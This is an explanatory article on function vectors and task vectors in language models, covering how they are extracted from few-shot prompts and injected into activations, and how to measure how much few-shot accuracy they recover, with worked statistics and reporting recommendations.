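# Function vectors and task vectors: how much few-shot accuracy they recover without examples

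## Few-shot prompting and the vectors taken from it

Function vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that researchers copy from a language model while it processes worked examples of a task. When they insert such a vector into the model as it processes a new input without examples, the model often performs the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues) independently reported this effect in October 2023. Later work has measured how much of the benefit of examples a vector can replace. The results also bear on how far a model's failure without examples reflects a missing ability.

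### One task, two prompts

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and predicts what comes next. The prompt "big →" doesn't specify a task, so "small" would be a reasonable continuation, but so would "large", "bigger", "BIG" or the French "grand". Even a model that can produce opposites may therefore give a different answer.

The prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →" is much clearer. Each completed pair is a demonstration, and "big", the input left for the model to answer, is the query. In-context learning is performing a task from demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Few-shot accuracy is accuracy with demonstrations before the query, and zero-shot accuracy is accuracy without them. "10-shot" means ten demonstrations.

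*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made most of this vocabulary standard. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in a prompt of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often grew with model size.

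In their zero-shot condition, Brown and colleagues gave the model a written instruction in place of demonstrations. They still thought the setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, since a person too might not guess the expected format without an example. Work on function vectors usually drops the instruction as well. Hendel and colleagues used the query followed by an arrow, and Todd and colleagues put the query after "Q:" and ended the prompt with "A:". In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the query and a tab character. Low zero-shot accuracy in these experiments is therefore partly due to prompts that contain no description of the task.

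Demonstrations can also be ambiguous about the task. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which some pairs fit more than one rule, such as both changing a word's letters and copying the word. For example, "Rome → Rome" would fit both capitalizing the first letter and copying. It would take another pair, such as "table → Table", to rule out copying.

### Tokens, layers and the running sum

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

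In the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →", the final token is an arrow, which by itself has nothing to do with opposites. To answer "small", the model has to move information about the query and the demonstrations from earlier in the prompt to the arrow's position.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes moving information between tokens as the basic action of an attention head. For the current token, the head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one. It takes some information from each of their hidden states, mixes it in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. Which tokens a head draws on is separate from what information it takes from them. The heads in a layer work in parallel.

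GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters used throughout this literature, has 28 layers of 16 attention heads each, or 448 heads in all. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 80 layers of 64 heads each, or 5,120.

Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes every token's hidden state separately and moves nothing between positions. Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrites the hidden state. They add to it. For the last token, Todd and colleagues write this as

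h_l = h_(l−1) + m_l + Σ_j a_lj

Here h_l is the hidden state after layer l, m_l is the output of that layer's MLP, and a_lj is the output of its head j. These vectors all have the same number of dimensions. Because h_(l−1) is a sum of the same kind, h_l equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the MLPs and heads through layer l. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream.

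The sum matters for two practical reasons. A head's output is a term of its own, so a researcher can take it out, average it over many prompts and add it to the outputs of other heads. And because vectors from different layers have the same length and enter the same total, a vector made from heads in several layers can go into a single layer:

h′_l = h_l + v

Todd and colleagues support this mixing of layers with an earlier finding that swapping adjacent layers of such a model changes its behavior little.

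The equation is exact only at layer l. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later MLP and attention head takes the altered hidden state as input and transforms it non-linearly, so the resulting change in the final hidden state is neither v nor a simple function of v. The architecture therefore doesn't guarantee that adding a vector will have the intended effect, and the evidence for function vectors has to come from experiments.

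### Recording an activation and injecting it

Activations are the hidden states and head outputs that a model computes for a particular prompt. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt. To record an activation, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and saves the vector at a chosen layer and token. To inject it, the researcher runs the model on another prompt, puts the saved vector into the hidden state at a chosen layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual.

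Kwon, Choi and Sohn compare three runs in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026). The first prompt contains only the query, and the second contains the demonstrations followed by the query. The third also contains only the query, but a vector computed from the demonstrations is injected into the activations. In the running example, the experimenter would take a vector from prompts full of opposites, inject it at the arrow of "big →", and count an answer of "small" as a success. Since the demonstrations are not in this prompt, they can affect the answer only through the vector.

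"Putting in" a vector can mean adding it to the hidden state, as Todd and colleagues do with function vectors, or replacing the hidden state with it, as Hendel and colleagues do with task vectors. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found task vectors more effective than function vectors at late layers. They suggested one possible cause is that adding a vector keeps what the earlier layers computed, while replacing the hidden state erases it.

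Either way, the experimenter needs to interrupt the model partway through its computation. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do this with a few lines of code. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), forcing three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value makes the model produce "lie" where it would have produced "truth". Companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally do not expose intermediate activations, so their customers cannot run such an experiment. NDIF is a shared service that hosts large open-weight models and runs researchers' interventions on them, but it cannot help with models whose owners keep the weights private.

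As a result, research on function vectors relies on open-weight models, often small ones. This is common across interpretability research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although much stronger open models existed by then.

Outside groups that test the most capable models for dangerous abilities face the same barrier. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and examining outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals) and white-box access (activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further). They report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing*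 (2026) likewise describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited". Evaluators with only black-box access cannot use a function vector to check whether a model that fails a test still has the ability.

### Where the vectors and their names come from

Hendel and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google DeepMind, started from learning theory. A model could in principle consult its demonstrations afresh for every query, for instance by looking up the most similar one. They asked whether it instead boils the demonstrations down to a rule and then applies the rule. In their notation the hypothesis is

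T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The left side is the ordinary output of the model T, given the demonstrations S and the query x. On the right side, A turns the demonstrations into a single vector without using the query, and f answers the query using that vector but not the demonstrations. They proposed that the layers up to some middle layer compute A and the remaining layers compute f. Their task vector is the hidden state of the last prompt token at that middle layer, recorded when demonstrations precede the token.

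Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University first averaged the hidden state of the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then looked for a more effective representation and traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, ten of the 448 in GPT-J. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of heads chosen for their causal effect on the task. They compare it to a reference to a function in a computer program, because it triggers a procedure in later layers rather than performing the task itself.

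The two preprints went online on the same day, according to the project page for Todd and colleagues (2024). In-context vectors, from Sheng Liu and colleagues, followed in November 2023. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) explains that they are computed from the differences between a model's activations on contrasting examples of a behavior. They are added to every layer of the model, while a function vector is usually added to one layer, about a third of the way up.

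Later papers use the two terms loosely. Yanaka and Yamamoto say "function vector" for both the Hendel and the Todd kind. Kwon and colleagues call the whole family "task vectors". Wang and colleagues compute a function vector from a single prompt instead of averaging over many. The original, narrower senses are more useful for comparing results, because the two vectors come from different places in the model and are inserted back in different ways.

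"Task vector" also has an older meaning that has nothing to do with prompts. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, took a model, trained it further on one task, and subtracted the old weights from the new:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the weights before the extra training and θ_ft for the weights after it. Adding τ to the original weights gives the further-trained model, and subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction. For example, when τ came from training GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracting it from the original model reduced the share of toxic text in the output from 4.8% to 0.8%. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are giving the name "task vector" a second meaning.

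Accuracy gains from the two kinds of task vector support very different conclusions. Ilharco and colleagues' task vector has one entry for each model weight and comes from further training, so adding it may give the model an ability it lacked. A task vector made of activations is only as long as one hidden state and comes from a run of the unaltered model. It can supply what the demonstrations conveyed, but the model's existing weights must do the rest of the computation.

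### What the vectors might show

Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognizes one it met in training. The second reading has a simple mathematical form, which Kwon and colleagues use to motivate task vectors:

P(y | x, Z) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | Z) dv

Few-shot prompting can be described as two steps. The language model infers the likely task v from the demonstrations Z, P(v | Z), and then gives the answer y that the task requires for the query x, P(y | x, v). On this description, injecting a vector supplies v directly and skips the first step. If a vector taken from pairs of countries and capitals produces the right capital for a country not in those pairs, the capital must have come from the model's weights, and the demonstrations served mainly to identify the task.

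To find out whether real models behave this way, we need to measure how much few-shot accuracy returns when a vector replaces the demonstrations, and on which tasks. Where accuracy does return, we can ask what that shows about the abilities the model already had.

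## Measuring how much of the gap a vector closes

An experiment with function vectors or task vectors normally measures three accuracies for each task: A_zero on the bare query, A_vec on the bare query with the vector injected, and A_few on the query after demonstrations. Researchers summarize these accuracies in different ways, and the choice of summary can make a weak result look strong.

The simplest summary is the accuracy ratio:

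accuracy ratio = A_vec / A_few

Hendel and colleagues use it when they report that task vectors keep around 80–90% of few-shot accuracy. Because A_zero does not appear in the formula, a vector gets credit for queries that the model could answer without it. The share of the gap recovered removes that credit:

share = (A_vec − A_zero) / (A_few − A_zero)

The share is 0 if the vector leaves accuracy unchanged and 1 if it works as well as the demonstrations.

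Todd and colleagues instead give the model each test query after ten demonstrations, discard the queries it gets wrong, and report the vector's accuracy on the rest. Few-shot accuracy on this filtered set is 100% by construction, so they interpret the vector's accuracy as the proportion of the model's performance that the vector encodes.

### Four worked examples

Hendel and colleagues published all three accuracies for 18 tasks on seven models, so we can compare the measures on the same results. The models below come from Meta's original LLaMA family and Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. In the "list first" task, the model has to output the first letter of a short list.

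| Model and task | Zero-shot / vector / few-shot | Accuracy ratio | Share of the gap | Accuracy after Todd and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, antonyms | 0.19 / 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 | between 0.68 and 0.93 |
| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 0.10 / 0.26 / 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.24 | between 0.03 and 0.34 |
| LLaMA 30B, list first | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
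| LLaMA 13B, next letter | 0.31 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

Hendel and colleagues did not apply the filter, so the last column gives the range of filtered accuracies consistent with their totals. If they tested antonyms on the same 50 queries in both conditions, LLaMA 13B answered 37 correctly with the vector and 40 with demonstrations. It must have answered between 27 and 37 queries correctly in both conditions, so its filtered accuracy is between 27/40 and 37/40. Filtered accuracy can never exceed the accuracy ratio on the same queries, because the ratio also counts queries that the model gets right only with the vector.

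How far the ratio and the share differ depends on b = A_zero / A_few, the fraction of few-shot accuracy that the model reaches with no help:

share = (ratio − b) / (1 − b)

A vector that does nothing has a ratio of b and a share of 0. For antonyms, b is 0.24 and the vector nearly matches the demonstrations, so the two measures are close. For "list first", b is 0.96 because the model usually continues a list of letters and an arrow with the first letter, even without demonstrations or a vector. A ratio of 0.98 on this task is therefore barely better than the 0.96 that a vector that does nothing would get.

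The choice between the accuracy ratio and the share of the gap closed matters in recent work too. Kwon and colleagues tested vectors on eight text-classification benchmarks, including news topics and film-review sentiment. LLaMA-2-13B averaged 59.15% on the bare query, 60.02% with a function vector and 82.97% with 30 demonstrations. The function vector therefore has an accuracy ratio of 0.72 but closes only 0.04 of the gap. Hendel and colleagues' kind of task vector reached 69.40% on the same benchmarks. Its ratio of 0.84 is only moderately higher than the function vector's, but its share of 0.43 is more than ten times as high.

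Kwon and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't use accuracy. They compare the model's probabilities for the possible labels in the two conditions:

d_NTP = E_x [ D_KL( P_few(· | x) ‖ P_vec(· | x) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and E_x averages it over queries. A value of 0 means the vector reproduces the effect of the demonstrations exactly. Computing the measure doesn't require correct answers for the test queries, and lower values correlated with higher accuracy across four benchmarks and two models, with most correlations stronger than 0.6 in magnitude. Because it measures agreement with few-shot prompting, including its mistakes, a vector that corrected some of those mistakes could score worse. The measure also needs a reference point, and a natural one would be the divergence between the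 zero-shot and few-shot distributions.

### Small gaps and small test sets

Hendel and colleagues do not state how many test queries they used. All 252 of their vector and few-shot accuracies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 queries per task. Their zero-shot accuracies include values such as 0.19 and 0.31, which suggests 100 queries per task.

The standard error of an accuracy A measured on n queries is √(A(1 − A)/n). For LLaMA 13B on antonyms, this gives 0.06 for the vector and for few-shot prompting, and 0.04 for the bare query. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the share is approximately

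SE(share) ≈ √( SE_vec² + share² · SE_few² + (1 − share)² · SE_zero² ) / (A_few − A_zero)

The share of the gap recovered for antonyms is 0.90 ± 0.13, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.64 to 1.16. The vector clearly recovers most of the gap on this task, but the estimate is too imprecise for the second decimal to be meaningful. For English to Spanish on Pythia 2.8B, the share is 0.24 ± 0.10.

Because the formula divides by the gap, the error in the share grows quickly as the gap shrinks. For "list first" on LLaMA 30B, the gap is 0.04 and the share is 0.50 ± 0.55. The model answered 49 of 50 queries correctly with the vector. One fewer correct answer would have made the share 0, and one more would have made it 1.

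Even that error bar is too small. When a model answers all 50 queries correctly, the formula for a single accuracy gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true accuracy of 94% would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. In the letter tasks, the 50 single-letter test prompts probably repeat many of the same queries with different demonstrations, because the alphabet has only 26 letters, so they carry less information than 50 different words would. However, using the same queries in all conditions tends to correlate the errors, which can make the true uncertainty smaller than the formula suggests. Resampling whole queries many times and recomputing the share each time accounts for this correlation.

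Averaging over tasks helps if the accuracies are averaged before dividing. For LLaMA 30B, the average accuracies over all 18 tasks give a share of 0.84, while averaging the 18 separate shares gives 0.82. Nearly all of the difference comes from "list first", whose share is mostly noise.

Using more queries makes the estimate for a single task more precise. Reducing the standard error for antonyms from 0.13 to 0.05 would take about 350 queries. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) had enough for this in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, where most tasks have 512 question-answer pairs, including 50 set aside for choosing a layer. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) instead used many small tasks in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, with 3,096 tasks of 30 pairs each. This can give precise averages over many tasks, but on any one task a single answer changes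 accuracy by at least 3.3 percentage points.

### Shares above 1

In 10 of Hendel and colleagues' 126 combinations of model and task, accuracy was higher with the vector than with demonstrations. Some of these cases are probably chance. For example, LLaMA 13B's share of 1.10 on "next letter" comes from 50 correct answers with the vector and 47 with demonstrations. But "next letter" accounts for five of the ten cases, and on Pythia 12B its accuracy was 0.96 with the vector and 0.76 with demonstrations, a difference of about three standard errors. Few-shot accuracy is therefore a point of comparison that a vector can exceed.

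Todd and colleagues found a larger example when they tested on all queries, without their filter. The task was to name the capital of the last country in a list. GPT-J's accuracy was 32% with ten demonstrations and 60% with a vector built by adding and subtracting the vectors of three related tasks. Accuracy measured after filtering cannot exceed 100%, so it would not have shown this improvement.

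The filter also makes 100% a slightly too high standard, because some queries pass only because their particular set of ten demonstrations happened to lead to the right answer. With ten other demonstrations, the model would probably miss a few of them. A second few-shot run on the filtered queries would give a fairer standard. Todd and colleagues repeated their zero-shot tests on GPT-J without the filter and found only slightly lower accuracy on a few tasks. The filter would matter more where few-shot accuracy is low, since a vector could then score 90% on the filtered queries of a task that the model mostly fails even with demonstrations.

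### Three possible baselines

So far the baseline has been the bare query. Todd and colleagues also injected vectors into shuffled-label prompts, which contain ten demonstrations whose outputs they had randomly reassigned. These are their averages for GPT-J over six tasks, after filtering, with shares computed from them:

| Vector | Bare query: without → with vector | Share | Shuffled labels: without → with vector | Share |
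|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 5.5% → 57.5% | 0.55 | 39.1% → 90.8% | 0.85 |
| Average hidden state of the last token | 5.5% → 9.5% | 0.04 | 39.1% → 79.5% | 0.66 |

The average hidden state looks almost useless against one baseline and fairly good against the other. A shuffled-label prompt for countries and capitals still shows the question-and-answer format and a list of capitals, though not which capital belongs to which country, so a vector has less to add. A model can also sometimes guess the task despite the wrong pairs, which would explain part of the 39.1%. The shuffled-label result helps test whether a vector adds the missing relation between inputs and outputs, but it is a poor estimate of how well the vector replaces demonstrations, since the prompt still contains ten inputs and ten outputs.

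A written instruction such as "Give the opposite of this word" would be a third baseline, though these studies usually leave it out. Suppose an instruction alone raised LLaMA 13B's antonym accuracy from 0.19 to 0.60. The vector's 0.74 would then close 0.70 of the remaining gap, compared with 0.90 of the gap measured from the bare query. If the instruction raised accuracy to 0.74, the vector would add nothing over it. The bare query is a reasonable baseline for studying what the demonstrations contribute. Testing whether a vector brings out an ability that ordinary prompting misses requires the instruction baseline, because nobody would normally test for that ability with only a word and an arrow.

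### How many demonstrations to compare with

Few-shot accuracy usually rises with the number of demonstrations, so the same vector closes a larger share of the gap when the comparison prompt has fewer of them. In one set of results from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), accuracy was 6.6% on the bare query and 63.3% with a task vector. It was 61.8% with one demonstration, 70.3% with two and 78.4% with four. The share closed is therefore 1.03 relative to one demonstration, 0.89 relative to two and 0.79 relative to four.

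Li and colleagues took task vectors from prompts with up to 32 demonstrations and divided each vector's accuracy by the few-shot accuracy with the same number of demonstrations. On 12 of their 14 simple tasks, both accuracies improved with more demonstrations and the ratio stayed fairly stable. The vectors therefore recovered a similar share of few-shot accuracy as demonstrations were added, which a comparison at a single prompt length can't show.

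The amount of data is harder to match for function vectors. Todd and colleagues average each head's output over 100 prompts of ten demonstrations, then compare the resulting vector, which draws on up to 1,000 worked pairs, with a ten-shot prompt. The comparison is still valid for testing whether one vector can hold the task.

Some published scores are calculated without few-shot accuracy. Wang and colleagues rate a function vector by its highest accuracy over a range of layers and scaling factors. Taking the maximum favors settings that did well by chance, unless the researcher chooses the setting on held-out queries. Wang and colleagues also divide the accuracy of vectors reconstructed from individual demonstrations by the accuracy of the original function vector, and report ratios close to 1. These ratios show that the reconstructions are about as accurate as the original, but not how much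 of the few-shot accuracy the original recovers.

### Which answers count as correct

Todd and colleagues look only at the model's most probable next token, and if the correct answer has several tokens, they count the first as the target. If the answer is "Port Moresby", the model might be marked correct for "Port" even if it would have continued with "Louis". Li and colleagues let the model write out its answer and require an exact match with the reference. They note that this underestimates performance on antonyms and translation, where several answers can be right. In a separate test with natural sentences, Todd and colleagues accept an answer if the target word appears within the next five tokens.

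Exact matching doesn't bias the comparison against the vector if it rejects the same fraction of good answers in every condition. It then multiplies all three accuracies by the same number, which cancels out of both the ratio and the share. But if the model learns something about the reference answers from the demonstrations that the vector doesn't convey, such as a preference for common words or a particular spelling, the number no longer cancels, and part of the missing share would reflect answer style.

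Many studies avoid the problem by choosing tasks with one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues used only such tasks, and Todd and colleagues kept only antonym pairs in which both words are single tokens. The vector then has to influence only one prediction, so closing a large share of the gap on these tasks doesn't show that it would do the same for longer answers.

Kwon and colleagues narrow the choice further by counting only the probabilities of the task's own labels, which explains much of their high zero-shot accuracy. With two labels, random guessing gets about half the queries right. On Subj, a benchmark of subjective and objective sentences, LLaMA-2-13B scored 49.8% on the bare query and exactly 50.0% with the function vector in all five runs, as it would by always giving one label on a balanced test set. Few-shot accuracy was 82.3%, so the accuracy ratio is still 0.61, while the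 share of the gap closed is 0.01.

Subtracting zero-shot accuracy works well here because it is already at chance level. When the model can answer with any token, zero-shot accuracy may be far below chance, and the share can also be misleading. For example, on a sentiment task with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model might score 0% zero-shot because it continues the review instead of classifying it. A vector that made it answer "positive" every time would raise accuracy to 50%. If few-shot accuracy were 90%, the share would be 0.56, although the model hadn't distinguished good reviews from bad ones. Using chance accuracy as the baseline whenever it is higher than A_zero makes the share 0 in this example.

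For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Todd and colleagues calculate this floor as the frequency of the most common label. For tasks that require choosing a word from a list, it is one divided by the length of the list. They leave out tasks on which few-shot prompting does no better than this floor, such as picking the alphabetically first word. Their averages therefore describe tasks that the model can learn from demonstrations.

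### What an evaluator should report

The three accuracies matter most, because any reader can calculate the ratio and the share from them. At a minimum, an evaluator should give:

- zero-shot, vector and few-shot accuracy on the same queries under the same scoring rule, with the number of queries;
- the exact zero-shot prompt, and accuracy with a plain written instruction;
- the number of demonstrations in the few-shot prompt and the number used to make the vector;
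- chance or majority-label accuracy;
- for filtered results, the fraction of queries removed and the accuracies on the full set;
- the share with a confidence interval, or only the raw accuracies if the gap is no larger than its own margin of error.

A high share can still hide a failed task, so some individual answers belong in the report as well.

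## Extracting a vector and adding it to a new prompt

Antonyms can illustrate both standard procedures, Hendel and colleagues' for task vectors and Todd and colleagues' for function vectors. Most of the work in extracting a function vector is finding which attention heads matter.

### Extracting a task vector

To make a task vector for antonyms and use it on the query "big":

1. Write a few demonstrations followed by a dummy query, which is a word of the same kind as the real query but different from it: "hot → cold, up → down, fast →".
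2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state of the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector, θ.
3. Start a second run on the real query alone: "big →".
4. When this run has finished layer L, replace the arrow's hidden state with θ.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the most probable next token. The answer "small" is correct.
6. To choose L, repeat the procedure for every layer on a set of development queries and keep the layer with the highest accuracy. Measure the final accuracy on other queries.

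The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so above layer L the arrow can attend only to "big" and to itself, and its hidden state now holds θ. Hendel and colleagues point out that any other token could replace the arrow, because step 4 overwrites its hidden state. Overwriting that state doesn't change the hidden states of "big", since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

GPT-J's antonym accuracy was 43% with the query alone, 68% with the task vector added and 78% with demonstrations. The vector therefore recovered 0.71 of the accuracy gain from demonstrations, with a standard error of about 0.2 if there were 50 test queries.

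### Why the query has to be a dummy

If the vector is recorded from a prompt that ends in the real query, attention heads may already have copied information about that query into the arrow's hidden state by layer L. A vector recorded from "hot → cold, up → down, big →" might contain the answer "small". Injecting it into "big →" would then produce "small" even if the vector contained nothing about opposites in general.

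If the dummy query is "fast", an answer that leaked into the vector would be "slow", which is wrong for "big", so leaked answers can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it.

Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but accuracy was poor, and they don't explain why. Perhaps an arrow token that can't attend to the word before it is too unlike anything in the model's training text.

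A task vector keeps some information about the dummy query, but this seems to have limited influence, since vectors made with different demonstrations and dummy queries were closer to vectors for the same task than to vectors for other tasks. A function vector doesn't need a dummy query, because it is averaged over 100 prompts with different queries and retains little about any one of them.

### Choosing the layer

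Before the first layer, the arrow's hidden state is the same in every prompt, at least in models like GPT-J and LLaMA that handle word order inside the attention heads. Replacing it there would leave accuracy at the zero-shot level. After the last layer, the hidden state already determines the next token, so replacing it there would make the model answer every query with "slow", the answer to the dummy query.

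L must be late enough that the arrow's representation already encodes the task from the demonstrations, and early enough that the remaining layers can still produce the opposite of "big". Accuracy on the development queries peaked at an intermediate layer, which was similar in all three LLaMA models even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

### Demonstrations of one task and a vector for another

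The procedure shows that the later layers can use θ to perform the task without demonstrations, but not that they do so in ordinary few-shot prompting, where they could also attend to the demonstrations.

Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of task A, followed by a query, and injecting a vector for a conflicting task B at the final arrow. The two tasks take the same kind of input but require different outputs. For example, the prompt might be "go → went, see → saw, take →" and the vector might come from verbs paired with their "-ing" forms. "Took" would match the demonstrations, and "taking" would match the vector.

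| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A without injection | Accuracy on B with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Letter to uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Without the injection, accuracy on task B must have been very low. The next-letter and uppercase tasks never have the same answer, so if 92% of the answers were right for the next-letter task, at most 8% could have been right for the uppercase task. The same reasoning gives at most 5% and 4% for the other two pairs, assuming no list begins and ends with the same letter. In most cases, therefore, the injection changed which task the model performed.

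Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on the vector and largely disregards the demonstrations. The experiment is good evidence that the layers above L rarely recompute the task from the demonstrations. However, the injection also erases any information about task A at the final arrow, so the later layers never receive two competing task representations at that position.

It is also unclear why the model failed on task B in 22–23% of cases in the first two pairs. If it gave the right answer for task A, the later layers were still using the demonstrations some of the time. If its answer was wrong for both tasks, the vector may have been inaccurate, as it sometimes is without any conflict. Hendel and colleagues consider both explanations plausible. They report only accuracy on task B for the conflicting prompts, and accuracy on task A would have helped to distinguish the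 two.

### From hidden states to attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with something close to a task vector, the hidden state of the last token averaged over many antonym prompts. They added this average at layer 12 of GPT-J while the model processed a new word without demonstrations, and the model produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

So the average hidden state contained some information about the task, but many of the outputs that add up to a hidden state are unrelated to it. Because information about the demonstrations can reach the last token only through attention heads, Todd and colleagues looked for the heads that carry it.

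For antonyms on GPT-J, the full procedure is:

1. Write prompts with ten antonym demonstrations and a query, and collect 100 that the model answers correctly.
2. Record the output of each of the 448 heads at the last token of every prompt. Average each head's output over the 100 prompts.
3. Write 25 more ten-shot prompts and shuffle the outputs of their demonstrations, so that the pairs are no longer opposites.
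4. Run the model on each shuffled-label prompt and note the probability of the correct answer. Then run the prompt once more for each head, replacing that head's output with its average from step 2, and note how much the probability rises.
5. Do the same for other tasks, average each head's results over all of them, and keep the ten heads with the largest average rise.
6. Add together the antonym averages of these ten heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
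7. Run the model on a new word without demonstrations, add the function vector to the last token's hidden state at layer 9, and read off the most probable next token.

The antonyms came from a set of 2,398 pairs. The original data sometimes listed several antonyms for one word, such as "difficult" and "complex" for "simple", so Todd and colleagues had GPT-4 choose one and checked its choice by hand. The scoring therefore accepts only one answer per word.

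### Averaging the heads

In GPT-J, each head first computes 256 numbers, and a matrix then converts them into the 4,096 numbers that the head adds to the hidden state:

a_lj = head_lj · W_lj

Here head_lj is the short vector from head j in layer l, and W_lj is that head's part of the layer's output matrix. Anyone repeating the procedure has to multiply by W_lj, because software often gives access only to the short vectors. Multiplying before or after averaging gives the same result.

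The average output of a head for task t is

ā_lj(t) = (1 / |P_t|) Σ_p a_lj(p)

where P_t is the set of prompts from step 1 and p is one of those prompts. For antonyms, a head's average should keep what the prompts have in common, including the relation between "hot" and "cold" or "up" and "down", while the particular words largely cancel out. The average also keeps anything else that the prompts share, such as their format, so at this stage it isn't clear which heads carry the task.

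### The causal indirect effect

Steps 3 and 4 address this. A shuffled-label prompt might contain "hot → down, up → slow, fast → cold" and end with "big →". The format is the same and the outputs are still ordinary English words, but the examples no longer show that the answer should be an opposite. If inserting one head's average output from the correct prompts makes "small" more likely, that head's output probably carries some of the missing information.

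Todd and colleagues call the size of this change the causal indirect effect (CIE):

CIE(a_lj | p̃) = f(p̃ | a_lj := ā_lj(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

In this formula, p̃ is a shuffled-label prompt, y is the correct answer to its query, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y. The notation a_lj := ā_lj(t) means that the experimenter replaces the head's output with its average. If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled demonstrations and 0.16 after the replacement, the head's causal indirect effect on this prompt is 0.06.

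A bare query would be less suitable for this measurement. The model can fail on "big →" for several reasons, including that the prompt doesn't show that the answer should be a single English word, so a head that carried only the format might score highly. The shuffled-label prompt avoids this problem. However, if the model infers the task despite the wrong pairs, the correct answer already has a high probability, which leaves less room for any head to raise it.

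To get one score per head, Todd and colleagues average the effect over prompts and tasks:

AIE(a_lj) = (1 / |T|) Σ_t (1 / |P̃_t|) Σ_p̃ CIE(a_lj | p̃)

AIE stands for average indirect effect, T is the set of tasks, and P̃_t is the set of shuffled-label prompts for task t. For GPT-J, each head's score is the average of 450 measurements, from 25 prompts for each of 18 tasks.

The scores are small even for the strongest head in each model, which raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of about 0.053 in GPT-J and about 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. So no single head comes close to supplying all the information about the task, and larger models may spread it over more heads.

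### Choosing the heads and adding their sum

For most tasks, Todd and colleagues found that accuracy on GPT-J stopped rising much after about ten heads. They increased the number roughly in proportion for models with more heads:

| Model | Heads used | Total heads | Injection layer | Total layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 448 | 9 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 1,024 | 11 | 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50 | 1,600 | 14 | 40 |
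| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50 | 2,816 | 15 | 44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 5,120 | 26 | 80 |

If A is the set of selected heads, the function vector for task t is

v_t = Σ_(l,j)∈A ā_lj(t)

Every task uses the same heads, and only their average outputs differ. On GPT-J, the vector for English to French is the sum of the ten heads' average outputs on translation prompts. This works because the heads with large effects were fairly consistent across tasks. The ten heads also gave useful vectors for extractive tasks, in which the answer appears in the input, although no such task had contributed to the scores.

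The selected heads are mostly in the middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down".

Scoring heads one at a time and taking the top ten does not necessarily give the best group of ten. Two heads that carry the same information can both score well even though the second adds little to the first, and two heads that are useful only together can both score near zero. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) suggest this as a reason why another way of choosing heads gave them better results.

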